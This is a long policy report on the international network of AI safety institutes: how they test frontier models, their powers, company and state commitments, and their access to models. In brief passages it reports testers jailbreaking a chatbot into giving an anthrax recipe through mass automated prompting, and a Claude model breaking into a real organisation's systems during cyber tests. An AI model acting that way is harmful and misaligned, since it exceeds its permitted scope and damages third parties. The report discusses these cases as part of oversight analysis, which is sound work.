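# Could the network of AI safety institutes become the basis for binding international rules on frontier AI?

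## What the safety institutes are and what their network does

Safety institutes are government bodies, or bodies with a government mandate, that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States launched the first two in November 2023. Since November 2024 the institutes and equivalent offices of nine countries and the European Union have worked together in an international network, which compares test methods, runs joint exercises and publishes guidance. The network has no power to make rules, but it has trained testers and working relations with the AI companies, which any rule-making body would need. This makes it a natural candidate for the basis of binding international rules on frontier AI.

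### Frontier models and how governments test them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Because the same model can write software, explain a laboratory method and carry out a series of actions on a computer, nobody can list its uses in advance as one could for a medical device. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build such models, and the frontier moves whenever one of them produces something stronger. Courtney Lang, writing for the Atlantic Council (2024), pointed out that there was no consensus on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" or a "general purpose" one. The European Union avoids this problem by measuring compute, the computing power used to train a model. Its AI Act puts requirements on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to *The AI Safety Institute International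 Network* (2024) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The network's members agreed on the outline of a sound evaluation in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in February 2026. The steps are easiest to follow in an invented example.

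Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model can break into a small company's computer network without human help. The testers first write down that question and what would count as a yes. They build twenty practice networks, sealed off from the internet, each with a planted weakness. They set the model up as an agent, meaning it can run commands, look at the results and choose its next step. They then try different instructions, add better tools and allow more computing time to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. If they do too little of this, a low score may reflect only poor testing. Once the set-up is stable, the model makes ten attempts on each practice network, 200 in all, and succeeds in 62.

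The testers then read the records of those attempts, because a success may be an accident, such as when someone left a password in a file, and a failure may come from a broken tool. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake on the way, which a check of the final result would miss. If all 62 successes hold up, the testers report a rate of 31 percent, with a range of roughly 25 to 37 percent if the attempts are treated as independent. The true range is wider because ten attempts on the same practice network resemble each other and so aren't quite independent. The testers also describe their elicitation, so that another institute can repeat the work, and state the main finding in words a minister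 can follow.

The 31 percent score has no consequences for the developer unless somebody with authority sets a capability threshold, meaning a score that is too high, and decides what the developer must do on reaching it. Most institutes have no mandate to impose such a threshold.

CSIS groups the institutes' work under research, testing and guidance, and likens them to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. But the highway agency also prescribes national safety standards, as AP notes in drawing the same parallel. A typical AI safety institute tests AI systems but does not prescribe standards for them.

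### From Bletchley to San Diego

The British and American institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in the first half of 2024, the EU with its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. At first these bodies dealt with each other in pairs. In April 2024, for example, the United States signed a memorandum with the UK on cooperation between their institutes and opened a dialogue with the AI Office on evaluation tools.

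The wider arrangement began at the next summit, in South Korea, where ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) on 21 May 2024. The statement is cautiously worded. The signatories affirm an "intention", express a "shared intent to take steps", and end with a "shared ambition" to develop a network. The steps "may include" sharing information about models and building evaluations together.

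Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members. Kenya became a member without having signed. According to CSIS, the US secretaries of commerce and state confirmed Kenya in September 2024 as the last of the initial group. This would be very odd in a treaty organisation, which a state normally joins by accepting the founding text. Within four months, the list of members differed from the list of signatories, apparently without anyone needing to amend anything.

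The United States chaired the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called itself "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". The members planned to work on research, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They qualified each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" and made the whole programme subject to their existing mandates.

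In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and confirmed the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK became Network Coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), called the change a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. By contrast, NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the US centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for US interests there.

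Outside observers noticed that the network had dropped "safety" from its name. The regulatory news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The digital-policy project CADE, in *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, read it more favourably, as a turn towards comparable, scientifically grounded methods and away from "institutional safety frameworks". The US government made similar changes at home. The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in June 2025, and in May 2026 NIST dropped it from the name of the attached consortium of companies and universities, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported.

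The network's members kept working together on testing, and in July 2026 they completed their first best practice guidance, which AISI introduced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But their agenda looks narrower. In San Francisco they had agreed to a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI and a research agenda on synthetic content (images, sound and text that AI generates). By February 2026, AISI was listing as an open question whether an evaluation should rest on a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. A US government that dislikes AI regulation probably finds it easier to stay in a forum on measurement, and keeping the United States in the network matters a lot. But the members now have less of a shared position on which risks the measurements are meant to address.

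### The members compared

The network has had the same ten members since its launch: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI repeated this list in July 2026. NIST calls them "ten countries", counting the EU as a country.

The bodies that represent these members differ a great deal in what they can do.

| Body | Legal position | Size | Access to models |
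|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department; no power to compel | About $80 million a year | By agreement with developers |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Unit of the Commerce Department; no power to compel | $10 million a year, about 30 staff | By agreement with developers, often before release |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission; enforces the AI Act against developers | Large hiring push from July 2026 | Can demand documents and run its own evaluations |
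| Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a public agency for information technology; no power to compel | About 23 staff | By agreement with developers |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Part of the industry department; no power to compel | A$29.9 million over four years | By agreement with developers |

The British institute has by far the largest publicly known budget of any national institute. AP puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British, and the $80 million in the table is derived from that ratio. But no British law requires companies to hand over their models, so the institute depends on goodwill for access. It has already lost and regained that access.

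The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In October 2026 it took the full name shown in the table, shortened to CAISSI, because the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". It has worked on a voluntary basis throughout. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks as voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

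Companies have nonetheless given the centre considerable access to their models. In 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release, in addition to renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on versions whose developers had weakened the safeguards so that testers could probe for dangerous abilities. The White House was reportedly considering a compulsory review at the time, but the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June kept it voluntary, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a note to clients by the lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026).

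The centre has unusually good access but very little funding and no stable leadership. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in the last budget round, of which $10 million was for the centre, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put the centre into statute, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. One director lasted days in April 2026 and the next a few months. AP found that by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. An earlier Reuters story, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report of a plan to move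 three senior officials there.

Some people quoted by AP think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money, and they may be right. But the value of an American result to the other members depends on being able to examine how the testers got it, and unpublished work from an office under political direction gives them little to examine.

The AI Office is a regulator, and none of the other four bodies in the table has comparable powers. Under the AI Act it can request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and request measures where a provider breaks the rules or a model poses a serious systemic risk. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's annual worldwide turnover. The Act applies to models on the European market, including those from American developers, and CSIS observed in 2024 that almost all the developers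 above the compute line were American. The AI Office's authority comes entirely from European law, so it would keep that authority if it left the network.

Some of the smaller members joined the network before they had an institute. Australia was a founding member in November 2024 and announced its institute a year later, with funding of about A$7.5 million a year. Kenya, the only African member, joined before it had given any details of an institute. Budgets in the middle group are also modest. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, and Singapore spends S$10 million a year. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, gives its centre roughly as much as Singapore or Canada gives theirs.

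### What the network lacks

The network was set up without a treaty. In its two founding texts, the Seoul Statement and the San Francisco mission statement, the participants write of what they "intend" to do. Neither text contains an obligation that a member could breach, or the usual treaty clauses on ratification and entry into force.

The network has no legal personality, the status that allows an organisation to sign contracts, employ people and make agreements in its own name. Its members set up a "forum" without a separate organisation, secretariat or headquarters. When the UK coordinates the network, the staff who do the work are British officials. A company that wanted to give the network an unreleased model would in practice have to give it to one or more member institutes, each under its own country's law.

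The network's founding texts provide for no common budget or membership fee. NIST's (2024) fact sheet on the San Francisco meeting advertised more than $11 million in funding, but that figure could mislead because it combined separate pledges for research on synthetic content: $3.8 million from the US aid agency, about $1.4 million a year from Australia's science agency, $1.8 million a year from South Korea, and the rest from two philanthropies and a fund that AI developers support. Each donor kept control of its own contribution.

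They also contain no voting rules. At the launch, NIST left "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" for the members to discuss, and the members' publications since then suggest that they proceed by consensus. The February 2026 paper shows that when participants could not agree on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, AISI recorded the matter as an open question. That is sensible for a scientific forum, but a body that had to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous to release could not leave that question open.

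The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has no power over companies. Its mission statement sets out plans for its members' own work and places no duty on developers. The founders came closest to influencing law in the Seoul Statement, which includes a line about promoting "the development and adoption of international standards". A technical standard is an agreed written method or requirement, and it is voluntary until a law or contract makes it compulsory, so even this route depends on legislation passed by others.

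Finally, China is not a member. It attended the Bletchley summit, but it did not sign the Seoul Statement and appears on no list of members. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) called its absence notable even before the first meeting. Of the two most important host states (countries where developers build frontier models), the network includes the United States but not China. The founding texts do not formally bar China, but they set out no admission procedure either. The present members would have to agree to invite it, and one of them now describes its participation as a way to counter authoritarian influence.

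## What it would mean for the rules to be binding

A rule is binding if breaking it is a legal wrong for the state or company it addresses. A government that breaks a treaty owes reparation to the states it has injured, and they may retaliate in ways that international law would otherwise forbid. If it breaks a declaration, it owes them at most an explanation. Everything the network has published is non-binding, like a declaration. Three prominent sets of promises on frontier AI are also non-binding, even though their texts and signatories use phrases like "strict compliance" and "morally binding".

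### Obligation, precision and delegation

People who ask for binding rules usually want more than legal force. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures how law-like an international arrangement is along three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the parties, so others can judge their conduct by the procedures and arguments of international law, and often of domestic law. Precision means that the rule states unambiguously what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation means that the parties have authorized a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and possibly make further rules.

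Each of these is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security in Europe, is moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it had no legal force. The European Economic Community's original competition rules were mostly vague, but they became a rich body of law because European courts and officials had the authority to fill in the details.

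Even a treaty can bind its parties loosely. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if, in its own judgement, extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Other treaties only require a government to "endeavour" to do something, or to act after considering its own circumstances. States would probably want provisions like these in a treaty on frontier AI, so how much it constrained them would depend on its terms as well as its legal form.

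Precision matters more in agreements between states than in national law. A national law can forbid reckless driving without defining it, because courts will work out the meaning case by case. Few international bodies have the authority to do this, so governments usually interpret a vague commitment for themselves. Abbott and colleagues rank commitments by precision, and those at the bottom of their scale are so general that nobody can determine whether a party has complied. They also warn against confusing precision with strictness. Drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign that reads "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

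Precision and delegation are hard to separate in rules for frontier AI. A precise capability threshold, such as a score on a named test, may be out of date within a year, and states rarely amend treaties that fast. The alternative is a broad rule plus a body with authority to update the details, but states tend to resist delegating that authority. When governments negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States pressed for precise definitions of each crime to avoid delegating broadly to the court. The later article *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that high precision may be a sign of low delegation. Safety institutes would be an obvious choice to write and update the technical details, which is a large part of the case for building on them.

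Abbott and colleagues left enforcement and compliance out of their definition because virtually no international institution has a central enforcer, and because researchers couldn't test whether legal form improves compliance if the definition already assumed it. A rule on frontier AI could therefore be binding without an international police force. A reasonable standard would be high obligation, enough precision for an outside tester to tell whether a developer has complied, and enough delegation that someone other than the developer decides. Obligation alone makes the rule binding, but without precision and delegation each party judges its own compliance.

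The network scores low on obligation and delegation. This isn't unusual, since many working agreements between national agencies are explicitly non-binding. If its test methods become more exact, they will resemble the technical standards that Abbott and colleagues group with the Helsinki Final Act as high in precision but low in obligation and delegation.

### States and companies, development and release

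A treaty binds states, but companies build most frontier models, so an international rule on developers normally takes two steps. Governments promise each other to impose a duty on companies, and each then does so through its own law. A government that fails to pass the law breaches its obligation to the others, while a company that breaks the law commits an offence or a civil wrong in that country.

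Either step can happen without the other. The Financial Action Task Force's recommendations on money laundering are not a treaty, but banks have binding duties because governments wrote the recommendations into national law. Ten countries could pass matching AI laws without a treaty, and developers in all ten would face penalties for breaking them. But any of the ten could repeal its law the next year without breaking an obligation to the other nine. A rule is internationally binding in the strict sense only if governments owe it to each other. The European Union is a partial exception, because its AI Act applies directly to companies in every member state and no member state can repeal it alone.

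Rules also differ in when they apply. A rule on release applies when a company offers a model to customers, so there is a product, a date and usually a market that a regulator can close. A rule on development applies earlier, to training and to use inside the company. Development rules are much harder to write and check, but some dangers arise at that stage. For example, someone may steal an unreleased model, or an agent may break into outside systems during a test. The institutes' best-established work is testing models shortly before release, which suits a release rule better than a development rule.

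### What companies promised in Seoul and Washington

Recent practice falls some way short of the standard above. The table scores the three sets of promises and, for comparison, the EU's AI Act, which is binding but regional.

| Text | Addressed to | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | Companies | Low: voluntary | Low, apart from a deadline for publishing a framework | Low: each company judges itself |
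| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Companies | Low: "morally binding" | Low to moderate: fixed steps, later with dates, but no required results | Low: auditors whom the companies hire |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security (November 2026) | States and companies | Low: a declaration | Low: no shared thresholds | Low: relies on national authorities |
| EU AI Act | Companies on the European market | High | Moderate | High: the AI Office and the courts |

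The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the same day and summit as the Seoul Statement that led to the network, but companies made them. The text archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) begins with sixteen names, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

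Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy" the model. That is a strong promise, but the companies called their commitments voluntary, each chose its own thresholds, and each could change its approach as long as it explained why. Governments might contribute to the thresholds or receive confidential information "as appropriate".

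Only the promise to publish a framework had a clear deadline, so outsiders could count the signatories that missed it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework by November 2025.

The frameworks that did appear are much harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have reached 54 percent. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, and criteria taken from industries with decades of practice are demanding.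 The scores also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

The vagueness problem doesn't depend on the exact scores, though. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. The researchers concluded that it was hard to tell from such documents whether a company had kept its commitments. Much of what the companies promised in Seoul is therefore near the bottom of the precision scale.

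Legislators have since given these frameworks some legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not make the promises in these frameworks more exact, and what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

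The White House Accord is shorter and more specific. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* described it as a one-page agreement that can't be enforced in court, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

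Each company agreed to four layers of control, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a committee of the board receives the reports. Monitoring during training matters because the Accord asks companies to prevent their models from hacking other systems, and a model can do that before release.

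Trump's phrase does not describe a legal obligation. Abbott and colleagues treat legal obligation as different in kind from an obligation that rests on morality alone or on coercion, because only a legal obligation lets the other side use legal procedures and remedies. The companies may still take the Accord seriously, since a president has many ways to make life difficult for a firm that embarrasses him, but the next president could drop this political pressure. Under American consumer law, a company that publicly promises one thing and does another may be guilty of a deceptive practice, so even a voluntary promise can create some legal risk. That risk would come from existing law, however, which protects consumers of the product rather than other countries.

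On 3 December the White House and the companies made the Accord more precise by agreeing that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Outsiders should be able to check whether the companies meet these dates. Judging whether the controls are any good will be harder, because the Accord contains no single testing method. It also doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor who works for the company and reports to its board can find problems, but has no authority to rule that the company has broken its commitments.

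The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. But Trump rejected new federal rules that week, although he was considering a ten-person oversight committee, according to the Australian think tank ASPI (2026). No other government signed the Accord, so even if Congress made it law, the United States would have no obligations under it to other countries.

### The Paris Call

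The Paris Call is the closest thing so far to an international agreement that gives the network a role. It came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, with about fifty participants in Paris and by video. Governments and companies signed the same text, whereas in Seoul they had signed separate ones.

The number of signatory states quickly grew from six to nine. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with four civil society groups and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. On 10 November, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom,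 and dated all the signatures 9 November. It listed only nine companies, omitting Sakana AI without explanation.

Of those nine states, only Canada, France, Japan and the UK are members of the network in their own right, while Finland and the Netherlands take part through the EU. The network's other six members, including the United States, were not on the list. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but his government did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Three large American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did sign.

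The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. They "recognize the role" that existing networks, including NAAIMES, can play in making evaluation methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. The network would help testers in Ottawa and Tokyo produce comparable results, but it would not decide which results are unacceptable. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The network might be a sensible host for the repository, though the text does not specify who would run it.

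The signatories' firmest promise is "strict compliance" with tough safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. How much this requires depends entirely on the authorities. Where legislators have already set demanding standards, as in the EU, companies must comply anyway, so the Call adds little. The American centre issues only voluntary standards, and it is unclear what strict compliance with those would mean.

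The word "recognized" may be the most useful part of that clause. Suppose the network agreed on a way to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the British government recognised a safety standard based on it. The companies that signed the Call would already have promised to comply, so nobody would need to renegotiate the declaration. The promise would still have no legal force until Parliament acted, but turning the network's technical work into a rule would take fairly few steps.

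Developers made more specific promises to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. The last condition favours companies, since one that gives outsiders little access today could argue that this is its existing practice. Developers also commit to building mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This is unusually explicit about development, but the text sets no threshold at which a company must use these mechanisms.

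Governments promised less than some reports suggested. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that policy makers had committed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, but in the signed text they only "recognize the need" for this. They do commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with serious incidents. The Élysée's version of the text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word from the same sentence.

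The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its content but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué also gave no timetable or sanctions.

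These critics are right about the Call, but "teeth" could mean sanctions, shared risk limits or a regulator. Sanctions would do little without shared limits, because nobody could say when a company should be sanctioned. Without a regulator, each company would judge for itself whether it had stayed within the limits. The network isn't a regulator and can't impose sanctions. It could help most with the limits, because somebody has to work out how to measure whether a model has crossed one.

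A defender of the Call could reply that binding law often starts this way. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, and governments later turned much of it into a binding covenant. A 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague, and the Montreal Protocol added precise rules two years later. Some leaders in Paris want more to follow. Libnanews reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had offered the expertise of the UK's institute and planned to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Macron spoke of beginning to regulate frontier AI, although Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) shows that he was talking mainly about a separate charter on child safety.

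But the ozone and human rights cases are successes that people remember. Abbott and colleagues took no position on whether international arrangements generally become more law-like. They mention the whaling regime, which stayed roughly as law-like as before, and exchange rates, where governments moved from fixed rates to a looser system. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that even the signatories don't all expect a single set of rules. The Paris Call and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" it refers to make binding rules somewhat easier to imagine, but neither text obliges anyone to negotiate them.

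### The argument for building on the network

The argument that the network could become the basis for binding rules has six premises:

1. The institutes can reach the models that matter, including models that a company has not released and may never release.
2. Their measurements are good enough for legal use, meaning that a regulator could act on a result and defend it against a company that disputes it.
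3. Their methods can become law, through legislation, standards or some other route that turns technical guidance into a duty.
4. Someone can verify compliance during development, and not only when a finished model reaches the market.
5. The host states, above all the United States and China, will take part.
6. Governments can design a body that does all this without ruining what makes the institutes useful, such as their technical staff and the willingness of companies to talk to them.

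If all six are true, the network could grow into an international body whose rules bind states and, through national law, developers. It could also supply test methods, trained people and results to a body that governments create separately. This second role is less ambitious. The network would not need its own treaty, budget or voting rules, and it could continue in this role even if some members refused to give it any authority.

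The argument would not always fail if one of its premises were false. If measurements are too unreliable for a legal threshold, governments could still require companies to follow procedures, such as submitting to an outside test and publishing the result. If nobody can verify what happens during training, governments could still regulate release. If China stays out, the other host states could still bind each other, although each would worry about falling behind a competitor that had accepted no limits. The argument depends more on the third premise, because test methods that no law adopts would place no new limits on developers.

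Some of the premises also conflict. Companies currently give the British and American institutes access by agreement, and they may share less with a body that can use the information to punish them. A legal right of access would only partly solve this, because testers also need the companies' engineers to explain how a model works and tell them where to look. Similarly, the United States is more likely to join an arrangement with vague duties and easy exits, but those features would make the rules weak.

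## Whether the institutes can get access to the models that matter

The institutes can get some kinds of access to some of the models that matter. The British and American institutes see many models shortly before release, but much less of the models that companies use only internally. In 2026 it became clear that an institute outside the United States can lose access because of a decision in Washington.

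### Kinds of access

The simplest kind of access is through an interface, where testers send requests and read the answers as a customer would. This is enough to find out whether the public product refuses dangerous requests. Testers at AISI, the British institute, got one chatbot to give them a recipe for anthrax by sending it thousands of automated prompts, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

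But testing a model through an interface is a poor way to measure what it can do, because it may refuse tasks it is able to perform. Testers need a version with the safeguards removed, which normally only the developer can supply. AISI had such versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and both broke into its hardest practice network in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The public versions might have refused at the first step.

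Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model, retrain it or study its inner workings. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, but several Chinese developers publish theirs, so an institute can test those models without permission. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of one such model, Kimi K3. AISI also found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that lost all its agreements with companies could therefore still test models close to the frontier of half a year earlier.

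Access to internal documents and staff means seeing training records and the company's own test results, and questioning its engineers. AISI has a little of this access, since its testers have probed the systems that some companies use to monitor AI internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed "employee-like access" for outside evaluators, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

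Finally, an institute that sees only models about to go on sale would be too late to catch problems that arise while a company is using a model internally. *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when Anthropic reviewed its past cyber tests, it found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. One of the three models was an internal research prototype.

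To enforce a rule on release, an outside tester needs a near-final version of the model, with and without its safeguards. A rule on development requires much more access. Suppose a company had to stop training once a model passed a certain score. The tester would have to know that the model existed and get a version from the middle of training with its safeguards off. The tester would also need enough records and time with the engineers to be sure that this was the model the company was training. The tester might not need to take the weights away, because the tests could run on the company's own computers.

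The institutes don't routinely have this kind of access, although AISI recognises the problem. AISI staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging during development itself, but added that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements". In the United States, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists giving the government more visibility into automated AI research as the first of its seven areas for action.

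### How British testers lost and regained access

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. Anthropic had just announced the model, which was so good at finding security flaws that the company would not release it publicly. AISI published its findings within six days. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked with Anthropic but could not test the model, and the European Commission would not say whether its AI Office had access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

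In June the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone reported a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days (Biometric Update). Forty-two security specialists asked the Commerce Department to lift what they called export controls, arguing that other models, including a Chinese one, had comparable abilities (iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). They may well have been right, but it matters more for the network that the directive excluded people by nationality, because an international testing body would by definition employ foreign nationals.

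AISI was running Mythos 5 by late July. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and AISI was not among them. The Financial Times reported that the exclusion was deliberate, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called it the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

AISI confirmed in a letter to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that Anthropic had made clear "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic's own announcement, quoted in Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, said the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Neither Anthropic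 nor AISI publicly explained why British testers had to wait.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. It cited two anonymous sources, one of them a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and the official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The White House and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*), but a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story ran as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from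 UK agency*.

The American official also described this as the policy for every new frontier model. That could be consistent with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra if American testers had gone first. The request may have delayed other testers' access rather than blocked it. But a delay can still do harm if the company releases the model before the second tester gets access.

On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. In his speech, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he described weeks of work with the US government and the companies "to retain access". Bloomberg called the outcome a reversal of American policy (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*), but Reuters noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access (The Indian Express).

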